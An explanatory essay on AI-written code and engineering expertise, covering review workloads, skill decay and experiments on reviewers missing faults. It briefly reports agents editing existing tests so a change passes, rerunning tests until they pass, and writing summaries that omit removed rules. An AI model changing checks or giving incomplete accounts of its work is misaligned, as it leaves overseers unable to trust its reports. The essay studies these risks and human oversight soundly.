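# From building to reviewing: AI-generated engineering work and how engineers gain and lose expertise

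## The argument that reviewers must first have been builders

Engineers' work on a design, whether for software, a circuit, a machine part or a bridge, divides roughly into building and reviewing. Building means producing the design oneself, such as by writing the code, laying out the circuit or doing the calculation. Reviewing means judging a design that someone or something else produced and deciding whether people may use it. AI systems now do much of the building in software and have begun to do some of it in other fields. Many engineers worry that a profession of reviewers would gradually lose the expertise needed for reviewing, because engineers gain that expertise mostly by building.

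Suppose an engineer maintains the software that a company uses to bill its customers. One evening she writes a paragraph asking an AI agent to rewrite the part that calculates tax. Overnight the agent changes 8,000 lines of code in sixty files, reruns the company's automatic tests until they all pass, and writes a summary. In the morning she has to approve or reject code she didn't write. The agent may have removed an odd-looking rule that a colleague added years ago for a good reason. The summary may not mention this, and the tests will catch it only if someone wrote one that covers the rule.

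An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little human input. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes software agents that analyse requirements, make a plan, write code, run tests and use the results to choose the next step. The engineer then receives a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. Reviewers read the changed lines, comment on them, wait for revisions, and then either merge the change into the shared code or reject it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, write that teams want review to catch defects, but also to spread knowledge and give several people a stake in the same code. Other branches of engineering have similar reviews. For example, a second engineer may check a circuit drawing before the factory makes the board.

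Real cases come close to the invented one. On January 6, 2026, an engineer on Microsoft's .NET team, which maintains a widely used software platform, boarded a cross-country flight with only a phone. By the time he landed, he had opened nine pull requests by instructing a coding agent, one of which added 8,359 lines. He estimated that each would take 30 to 60 minutes or more to review carefully, so a few hours of typing on a plane had created five to nine hours of work for his colleagues. Seven of the nine were eventually merged. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace with writing by accident, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it.

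Maintainers have responded differently to these large amounts of AI-written code. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a maintainer of Perl software describes personally reviewing and merging every pull request, and the agent was not allowed to merge any. Gabriel Scherer, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, refused an AI-written change of more than 13,000 lines. According to BestHub's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*, nobody had discussed the design beforehand and the project had too few reviewers to read the code. When someone asked the contributor about a copyright attribution in the files, he said that the AI had chosen it and he had not questioned it.

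Spelled out, the worry about expertise is an argument with five links:

1. Work moves from building to reviewing.
2. Good reviewing needs expertise.
3. Expertise comes from building.
4. Reviewer-only work therefore forms less skill and lets existing skill decay.
5. People who wanted to build leave.

Engineers often make parts of this argument in public. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used a language model to sort 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads by theme, then drew a map of causes and effects largely by hand. On their map, spending less time coding weakens engineers' coding skill, which makes them weaker reviewers, and their shallow reviews teach their colleagues less. One writer they quote asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" The map shows what practitioners believe. Agarwal and colleagues have not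 tested it, and they present it as a list of hypotheses.

### Bainbridge's irony

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out the middle step of the argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a plant because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the jobs they could not work out how to automate, which are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

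Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Operators who have only watched for years lose this skill and may perform like beginners when they step in. They also step in when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual control, may need the most spending on operator training.

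Bainbridge made the same point about knowledge. People recall what they use often, and she wrote that an operator's working knowledge of a process "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". The first supervisors of automated plants had run them by hand, and she reported some concern that the new systems depended on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

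Bainbridge relied on a handful of studies and on what people in the field had seen, and she did not measure how much skill supervisors lost. A control room operator may also have only seconds or minutes to act, whereas the engineer with the billing software can take the whole morning, run the program and ask the agent to explain its work. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". The fine timing that operators lose has no obvious counterpart in reading code. Her point about knowledge does carry over, and so does her question of by what standard an operator should judge a computer's decisions if the designers installed it because it decides better than the operator.

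Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the irony to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the possibility that people who stop doing hands-on AI research will lose the ground-level understanding they need to spot errors. Allan (2026), in *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, describes a "supervision paradox" in the training of junior engineers, and staff at the AI company Anthropic have described a "paradox of supervision" in their own work.

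### Where each link could break

For work to move from building to reviewing, agents have to take over most of the implementation and engineers have to spend the freed time judging the output. Engineers at OpenAI describe a code base that three of them produced in five months by directing agents, with about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professionals who already used AI assistants, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. The questionnaires date from October 2024 and April 2025, just before agents like Microsoft's became available, so the figure probably understates the change. It is less clear that engineers spend the freed time judging output, because what Vella and Blincoe call supervisory work includes directing an AI system as well as evaluating and correcting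 what it produces. The main argument against a shift from building to reviewing is that directing is itself a higher level of building, since the engineer still decides what the system should do and how its parts fit together.

Reviewers need expertise only if tests miss faults that matter. In the Microsoft experiment, the engineer asked the agent to make the software reject a kind of search pattern that it had always accepted. The agent made a clean change and edited the existing tests to match. Reading those edits, the engineer realised that the old tests recorded a deliberate decision, and he closed the request. Someone who did not know the team's habits could easily have approved it. Electronic Specifier's *AI schematic generation shifts the engineering bottleneck to verification* describes a similar case in circuit design, where an AI-drafted power supply has a sensible layout and recognisable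 parts, but the reviewer still has to check those parts against the battery's chemistry, the charging current and the order in which the voltages switch on.

One objection is that people often judge a result well without knowing how to produce it. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI’s Impact On Engineering Jobs May Be Different Than Expected*, Andy Nightingale of the chip-technology company Arteris imagines a mathematician who cannot program an FPGA, a chip that engineers configure after manufacture, but who knows whether its results are correct. Such judgment works when somebody can state the right answer in advance, but it would not have helped with the search patterns, where the open question was what the software should do.

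The argument depends on the claim that building teaches something which studying and reviewing cannot teach nearly as well. Hardly anyone disputes the weaker claim that building is a good way to learn. People who defend the stronger claim usually appeal to tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain mostly by practice and cannot fully put into words. A mechanical engineer may look at a bracket and feel that it is too thin at the corner before working out why. If reviewers spot problems this way, a checklist cannot teach the skill. The simplest objection is that reviewing is also practice, so people can get the same feel by judging many designs. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners who hold this view. One wrote that reviewing AI-generated pull requests "develops a critical eye for subtle bugs".

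If the strong version holds, reviewer-only work should do two kinds of harm. It should slow skill formation, which is gaining an ability one did not have before, and it should bring on skill decay, which is losing an ability one had, through lack of practice. How much harm matters as well as whether there is any, and researchers commonly express the amount as an effect size. The usual measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages in units of the spread of individual scores:

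d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose two groups of trainees take the same fault-finding test. One averages 70 points, the other 65, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. Then d is 0.5, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

The harm would also occur only if reviewing were poor practice. Newman and colleagues asked 322 developers at a large software company whether code review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches since AI-assisted writing arrived. Half agreed and 28% disagreed. These are opinions from one company, and nobody tested what the developers had learned. Those who deny the harm mostly say that AI speeds up learning more than the lost practice slows it. Daniel Rose, an engineer at ChipAgents, which develops AI for chip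 design, told Semiconductor Engineering that without AI his generation "would have to spend 10 years to develop to a senior position".

People who wanted to build will leave only if reviewing is a bad substitute for them and they have somewhere better to go. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. She thought that supervising without the skill to take over was among the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible". Vella and Blincoe found that software engineers felt more productive with AI while their concentration and mental workload got worse, which is a milder problem and still some way short of resigning. By contrast, Matthew Graham of Cadence, which makes chip-design software, thinks AI makes engineers happier by removing repetitive tasks and giving them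 more time for creative problems.

The links in this argument can fail separately. Engineers might quit out of boredom even if reviewing required no building experience, or they might stay and be content while their skills eroded. Departures would make the skill problem worse, because the people most likely to miss building are those who learned by building before agents arrived, and an employer cannot replace them with newcomers who never had the chance to learn that way.

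### Forming a skill, losing it, and needing it

Discussions of this argument often conflate three questions: whether new engineers develop the skill at all, whether experienced engineers lose it, and whether anyone will still need it.

An experiment in which beginners learn a programming language with or without AI help is evidence about how people form skill, but not about whether someone with fifteen years' experience gets rusty. To find that out, researchers would have to test experienced people before and after a long stretch without practice. The two problems also appear at different times. A company whose senior engineers keep all their abilities could look healthy for years and then run out of senior engineers because no one had been developing the skills to replace them. Mitchell and colleagues discuss both dangers, which need different remedies. Bainbridge suggested that operators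 who already had the skill take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, but this does much less for a person who never learned to run the plant.

Whether the skill is still needed depends on what agents can do and on what happens when nobody checks them, so no experiment on people can settle it. If AI does the reviewing too, engineers could lose the skill without much consequence for anyone else. In a vendor-sponsored survey reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% of respondents said AI already reviews agent-written code. Graham compares the change to driving. Motorists in the 1920s had to know how to refill the radiator mid-trip, and most drivers today could not find the radiator cap. "We will migrate the skills", he says of chip design. But drivers could forget about the radiator partly because cars became reliable and partly because garages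 employ people who still know about it. Kexun Zhang, head of research at ChipAgents, similarly acknowledges that although most junior chip engineers can work at a higher level, some people still have to know every level underneath. It is harder to say how those few would learn this once agents do the junior work that used to teach it.

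## How far engineers' work has moved from building to reviewing

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged per month within twelve months. The company, which sells a customer-support platform to other businesses, paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools and gave outside researchers access to its records. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests from a group of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Their results come close to directly measuring the first link in the argument, that work moves from building to reviewing.

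The engineers got close to the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, while the share of pull requests carrying the company's "created by AI" label rose from near zero to about 90%. The company attached that label by a process that He and colleagues did not control, so some of the labeled pull requests may contain a lot of human-written code. Even so, AI tools had taken over most of the implementation in about a year.

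To find out how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they first used an AI tool. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed (a difference-in-differences design). Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the old level by April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred among users and non-users at the same time, in early 2026, so this method cannot identify its cause. The extra pull requests look like real work. The median one grew from 35 changed lines to 61, while splitting up work to hit a target would have made them smaller.

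### Twice the reviews per reviewer

Across the company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times over its level in early 2025, and the number of people acting as reviewers grew 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore grew by

3.1 / 1.5 ≈ 2.1

which He and colleagues give as 2.0, presumably from unrounded figures. Since the typical pull request also got longer, the amount of code to read per reviewer probably grew by more than that.

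The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company did not ask its reviewers to read twice as much. He and colleagues also separated reviews in which a person wrote a comment from approvals without one. The last two columns of this table apply their percentages to a volume that grows from 100 to 310 pull requests.

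| What happened to the pull request | Share before | Share at the end | Per 100 before | Per 310 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% | 50 | about 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| An AI reviewer examined it | about 19% | about 84% | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests that people commented on rose from 39 to 65, but there were also 50% more reviewers, so each reviewer commented on about as many as before. The company's records also show that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

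A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully and found no problems. Some evidence suggests that reviewers took care over at least part of the AI-written work. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The slowest tenth of the pull requests that people commented on took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company shortened its overall waiting times by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the study it began to approve some automatically after an AI review.

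The study found no visible drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. These coarse measures would miss code that works now but that nobody can modify a year later, because engineers usually undo a change when something breaks soon afterwards. Much of the growth also came in the last months of the study, which left little time for problems that develop slowly to appear.

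This company was close to a best case for AI adoption, and He and colleagues think its gains are nearer an upper bound than an average. Even there, developers' output rose by only about 12% in code repositories created before 2022, too small a change to distinguish from zero, compared with 44% in newer ones. Engineers who maintain older systems may have seen much less of the shift to reviewing.

### Far more code and slightly more software

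Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied a much wider group of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same week would have been unreliable because many people who seem not to use AI use it privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

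| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with fresh human effort. How much the stage produces depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that AI output is a poor replacement for the human effort that comes after it. If X is the incoming AI-assisted output, H is human effort, and both count equally, the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

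Y = [½ · X⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³]^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, Y is 1. If X rises to 2.8 and people put in no more effort, Y rises only to 1.24, and it never exceeds 1.26 however large X becomes. If people also put in 50% more effort, Y reaches 1.80. The equal weights here are for illustration, and Demirer and colleagues fit their own. On this account, the time engineers save on writing is valuable when they spend it on the later stages, where Demirer and colleagues name reviewing pull requests and launching applications as the human bottlenecks.

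Pull requests grew 2.5 times but the number of projects only 1.5 times, which is good evidence that something after writing the code holds output back. A shortage of reviewers is one possible reason, but people may also have run out of things worth building. Demirer and colleagues checked four application marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and saw a broad increase in new applications since mid-2025 but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. They can't tell whether the extra applications were poor or whether users had not found them yet. If the scarce human contribution is deciding what is worth making, engineers' remaining work is closer to design than to checking.

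### What engineers say they do

Neither study recorded how engineers spend their hours. Survey results on this differ in places, partly because different people answered different questions at different times.

The earliest measurement comes from Vella and Blincoe. Of the 101 people who answered the second of their two questionnaires, 82% reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more. Respondents rated six tasks on a scale from 1 (much less time when using AI) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning no change. Writing code averaged 1.93 by the second questionnaire. Reviewing code was the only task that averaged above 3, and only slightly, at 3.15.

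Ninety-five engineers answered both times, and 88 gave answers complete enough to compare. Vella and Blincoe grouped designing, writing and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) as creation, and reviewing, testing and debugging as verification. Over the six months, the average score for creation fell from 2.51 to 2.40, and the average score for verification rose from 2.77 to 2.92. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the increase in the gap between the two scores, from 0.26 to 0.53, is significant.

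Both averages are below 3, though, which means these engineers thought AI had cut the time they spent on both creation and verification, with the larger cut in creation. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the saved time went into supervisory work, which their six labels did not capture. This is a reasonable guess based on respondents' written answers, but nobody measured the hours. In early 2025 the most common tools were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and engineers using them mostly accepted or rejected short suggestions.

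*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) surveyed 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, between June and September 2026, when agents were common. Participants rated 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The statement about reviewing other developers' pull requests scored 3.25 with AI and 3.92 without, the opposite of what we would expect if engineers were becoming reviewers. Eighteen people rated it lower with AI, thirty rated it the same, and nobody rated it higher.

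Reading documentation also dropped from 4.25 to 3.31, and stepping through a program with a debugger, which runs code one line at a time, dropped from 3.92 to 2.69. Respondents also felt they had less control over design and architecture (4.54 without AI, 3.38 with it) and switched between tasks more often.

Mali and colleagues think reviewing fell because engineers now trust AI-written code more than human-written code. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from a rating, since respondents may have left reviews to an AI reviewer, run short of time, or been thinking of solo projects with no colleagues' code to review. The sample is also small and came from a university mailing list and online programming communities, and the ratings for work without AI rely partly on memory.

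Ratings for writing large blocks of original code were almost the same with AI (3.52) as without it (3.44), which looks odd next to Vella and Blincoe's result. Some respondents rated it higher with AI and others rated it lower. The most likely explanation is the wording. Someone who has an agent write 500 lines spends very little time writing code, but might well agree with the statement "I write large blocks of original code from scratch". If so, some engineers still regard code the agent writes as something they built themselves.

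Newman and colleagues have by far the largest sample, with 2,590 usable responses from one large company in July and August 2026. They also interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads. Among developers who had reviewed code professionally before AI-assisted coding arrived, 71% said that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In the same group, 56% said that they now spent more effort checking that a pull request addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed.

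This could be good news, as one interviewee expected automating the low-level checks to make room for much richer review of design. But reviewers who have moved up to design are hard to distinguish from those who have stopped reading the details, since both would say they now concentrate on the bigger picture. The same survey has signs of both. Among people who could compare the two periods, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Sixty percent more often encountered changes that were too large, and 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume, while 22% found it easier. One interviewee said he "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line", and another said "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

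These answers help reconcile the records of He and colleagues with the ratings of Mali and colleagues. A reviewer whose approvals have doubled but whose comments have not may feel that they review less than before. However, the two groups are different people, and nobody has measured how long either group spends reviewing.

### Chips, machines and materials

Outside software, most of the evidence is what managers and consultants say, so it shows what they expect better than how engineers spend their days. At a panel in March 2025, Shankar Krishnamoorthy, chief product development officer of Synopsys, said "Engineers have to evolve from being chefs to being good food critics", a phrase that has been widely repeated. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software and sells AI agents for it, ran the forum where the panel took place and published the account, *AI in Engineering* (2025). Brian Amick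 of the chip maker AMD agreed that engineers used to doing things from scratch would need to judge whether an AI system's solution was any good.

The panellists' descriptions of work at the time were more modest. NVIDIA's engineers were using chatbots to search the company's internal databases. Manoj Selva of Intel said his engineers had become faster but "we haven't cracked how to do things in a different way yet". He hoped AI would eventually find bugs that take an engineer two or three weeks to track down. Chip-design agents have improved since then, and Krishnamoorthy may turn out to be right. But he was predicting a change that would help sell his product, and nobody on the panel presented figures on how engineers spent their time.

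*The Intelligent Workflow* (Grosser, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with academics, practising engineers, company founders and executives. It describes mechanical, automotive and aerospace engineers moving from drawing a shape to setting the constraints it must satisfy and choosing among the results. To design a bracket, for example, an engineer specifies the loads, material, weight limit and manufacturing process, and software generates thousands of candidate shapes. Fast approximate physics models, trained on earlier simulations or experiments, discard most of them. A slower, more accurate simulation checks the rest, and the engineer picks one from those that pass and that the factory can make.

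She drew nothing, but she also did not review a design the way software engineers review code, by checking one colleague's work for mistakes. She used most of her judgment in setting the constraints, before any design existed. Grosser writes that "as generation becomes cheap, selection becomes expensive". He also warns of a verification gap, in which a shape satisfies every constraint the engineer listed but fails on one she forgot, such as resistance to cracking after years of repeated loading. A bracket with this fault can look sensible on the screen, so someone who only picks from the final list would need to know which constraints were left out.

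Physical testing is still a large difference between this work and software development. In Grosser's most concrete example, the company Aionics used simulation and machine learning to find a battery fluid for General Motors that works at −90 °C, compared with −20 °C for the best existing one. The project took less than three months, but people still had to make the fluid and test it. Grosser expects physical tests to become rarer and to be used mainly to check the models. He doesn't say how many engineers already work this way, and he often mixes what tools do now with what he expects them to do. His cases come from cars, aircraft, batteries and robots, so they don't show how far the work of civil and structural engineers has moved toward reviewing.

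### Reviewing, directing, and approving unread work

Few software engineers in these studies appear to be full-time reviewers. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours a week on review, or 15% to 25% of a forty-hour week, and the survey sampled people who had recently commented on somebody's code. At the company that ordered the doubling, reviews per reviewer rose by about the same factor as pull requests per developer. Counted in pull requests, the balance between reviewing colleagues' changes and producing one's own therefore stayed about the same.

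The way people produce their own code changed more. In early 2025 an active developer at that company opened about one and a half pull requests per working day, and by April 2026 about three, most of them with the AI label. Managers' output rose by 86% when they adopted AI tools, the largest rise of any group, and He and colleagues think that AI allowed people who had shipped little code to contribute more. All of these people were still making things rather than switching to reviewing. They directed the work by describing changes for an agent to carry out, and did some evaluation when they looked at the result and asked for corrections.

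Much therefore depends on how closely the person directing the agent looks at the result, because that person is supposed to be its first reader. Twenty-four percent of Newman and colleagues' respondents said that, at least half the time, they met authors who could not explain or justify a change. Among those who could compare, 49% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted writing, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something and hearing, "Oh, AI just did this and I left it like that".

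Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. They use "reviewability debt" to mean the work that falls on reviewers when generated code arrives without a rationale, proper testing or a person who will answer for it. Respondents were open to AI-written pull requests but wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and an author who replies. Rahman and colleagues also summarise a study of public projects by Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. When people do take part, they often steer the agent towards a better version instead of examining the code independently.

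Some code goes into use after its author has skimmed it, a colleague has approved it without comment and no one has acted on any objection from an AI reviewer. Nobody knows how much code gets through this way. At He and colleagues' company, 79% of pull requests received no written comment from a human reviewer, up from 61%, but many of those authors and silent approvers may have read every line. How far an AI reviewer makes up for code that people didn't read depends on how good the reviewer is.

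The first link is therefore about half right for software. Where companies have given agents free rein, mainly on newer code, engineers have stopped doing most of the implementation. Most of the time this freed seems to have gone to directing agents, and the extra reviewing has consisted largely of quick approvals. This weakens the picture of engineers as full-time reviewers, but the worry about expertise remains. Someone who directs agents all day and quickly approves their output gets little practice at writing or reading code, so the argument that reviewing is itself good practice applies only to engineers who still read the code.

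## What reviewing a design demands of the reviewer

To review a change properly, an engineer works out what it is for, builds a mental model of how the design behaves, predicts where it could fail, checks those places, and decides whether to approve it for use. These steps seldom happen in order, and each draws on knowledge that the change itself does not contain.

Suppose the company with the billing software lets customers pay in advance. An engineer asks an agent to take each charge out of the customer's prepaid balance, and to refuse any charge that the balance can't cover. In outline, the agent's code does this:

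1. Read the customer's balance from the database.
2. If the balance is smaller than the charge, refuse the charge.
3. Otherwise subtract the charge and store the result as the new balance.

The code is short and readable. Its tests confirm that a charge of 30 turns a balance of 100 into 70, and that the program refuses a charge of 130. Then two charges arrive at the same moment, and two running copies of the program handle them:

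| Moment | Copy A (charge of 30) | Copy B (charge of 50) | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | stores 70 | | 70 |
| 4 | | stores 50 | 50 |

The balance should be 20. Copy B overwrote what copy A had stored, so the customer got 30 worth of service for free. Programmers call this a lost update.

To recover the intent, the reviewer has to supply the unwritten requirement that every charge must count, even when two arrive together. Her mental model has to include the several copies of the program that the company runs side by side, which the changed lines don't show. To predict the failure, she has to know that another copy can act after one copy reads the balance and before it stores the new one. To check for the failure, she needs a test that makes both copies wait between reading the balance and storing it. The agent might also have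 wrapped the three steps in a transaction, which groups database operations so that they succeed or fail together. Many reviewers would find that reassuring, but a transaction doesn't prevent this fault under the default settings of PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to help. If 10 milliseconds pass between reading and storing, and a busy customer runs up one charge a minute at random moments, the chance that another charge falls within 10 milliseconds on either side is about

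2 × 0.010 s / 60 s ≈ 1/3,000

Someone who tries the feature a hundred times will probably see nothing wrong, but a company that processes a million such charges a month will have about 330 that overlap with another.

Reviewers need knowledge from outside software to spot some faults. The experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used short functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a trade. One function flagged an aircraft for maintenance only when its flying hours and number of flights had both passed their limits, though the rule is that either is enough. Another used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points. AI reviewers examined that function five times, and each time they objected to an assumption about the order of the data but accepted the method as correct. No people took part, but a programmer who knew nothing of finance would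 have had little basis for spotting the error either. Newman and colleagues heard of a similar case from a developer whose team had merged an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem. The team noticed only after the merge that the fix would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail.

### Where reviews of AI-written code go wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 Python programmers each do six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent delivered code that contained a planted fault but passed all the supplied checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic behaviour. Participants found and repaired the fault in 28 of 71 usable attempts (39%).

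In one task the program had to total a member's charges, and the planted fault made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would asking the agent to check its own work. A participant could expose it by entering a charge together with an equal refund, since the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

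| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Repaired the fault | 26 |

(Participants repaired two more faults without passing through these stages.) The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 attempts, people reran an old example or asked the agent to "check" the code without naming anything to look for. They had not predicted where the code might fail, although a log of their activity would have looked like a review. There was a smaller drop at a later stage, where the evidence was on the screen in five attempts but the participant did not see what it meant.

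Participants who rated themselves more skilled in Python repaired more of their faults. Beginners repaired two of twelve (17%), intermediates 39%, and advanced programmers eight of fourteen (57%). There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the trend is suggestive and the percentages are very rough. Prior use of AI agents made no detectable difference. Confidence did not indicate who had succeeded, since participants who missed a fault gave their work 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

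In a larger experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to judge AI-written assertions for short functions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks some rule, and participants had to say whether the rule was right. They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would give, and they were equally confident in both cases. Neither programming experience, Python skill nor practice at writing assertions predicted who did well.

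The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kaufman and Murali's functions stood alone, with no servers, customers or colleagues around them, so the task was closer to a logic puzzle and veterans could use little of what they knew about how systems fail. Their ten follow-up sessions, in which programmers reasoned aloud, also bear on the idea that experts feel a fault before they can explain it. Participants relied partly on intuition in 12 of 50 judgments, and those 12 included 7 of the 11 wrong answers. But only one of the ten had much experience writing assertions, so the intuition was mostly untrained for this kind of problem.

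Both experiments found that successful reviewers took longer. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though the longer time includes the repair. Kaufman and Murali's experiment involved no repair, and people who correctly rejected a bad assertion took 123 seconds, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it.

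How complex a change is seems to affect defect detection more than whether it is split into smaller parts. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), which predates coding agents, tested the common advice to split large changes into smaller coherent ones. The 28 developers reported fewer false problems when the changes were split, but found no more defects. For *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed revisions to a piece of code. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex, and a label identifying the writer as a person or an AI system had no clear effect.

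Familiarity with the code has less direct support, because the older studies that Rahman and colleagues review mostly asked developers what they thought made a good review. People can also easily overrate how many serious faults human review caught. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites an older classification in which only about 15% of the changes resulting from code review altered what the program does, while the rest tidied its structure or documentation. Monperrus, who argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that agents should take over reviewing, calls human reviewers unreliable at catching deep logical bugs.

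### Why AI-written work may be harder to check

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis gives several reasons for the difficulty. One is that reviewers lack what he calls a control gate. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, or the change will not work. A reviewer may approve an AI-written change that has passed its tests while mistakenly believing that she understands it.

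Psychologists call that mistaken belief the illusion of explanatory depth. In the original study, students judged how well they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers, but their attempts to explain them showed that they understood much less than they had thought. The illusion is stronger for how things work than for facts or procedures. Spinellis thinks it could well extend to algorithms and software designs.

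Reviewers have never had to think a design through the way someone writing the code by hand does, but when AI generates the code, the author may not have done so either. When a colleague wrote the billing change by hand, she had to think about how the balance gets read and stored, and the reviewer could ask her about it. The developers who told Newman and colleagues about authors unable to explain their own changes were describing reviews in which nobody had done this thinking.

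Spinellis also argues that a language model writes code to look plausible, so its faults look plausible too, whereas human mistakes often come from lapses that a second person, thinking differently, can spot. This is a reasonable guess but hard to test. A fair test would compare real AI faults with real human faults of equal severity, and the best-controlled experiments have varied only whether the code was labelled as AI-generated. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reading human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of similar length, which the researchers take to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults the practitioners found.

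AI-written explanations add to the difficulty. Kaufman and Murali attached a plain-English comment to most of their assertions and expected it to help, but on average it did not. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants judged 54% of the items correctly, against 63% with no comment, and were more confident. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be due to chance, but the evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions with or without comments, and the comments influenced how much of the AI's code they adopted, whatever their level of expertise.

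In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review to start from. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), those who started from the automatic review focused on what it had flagged, found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

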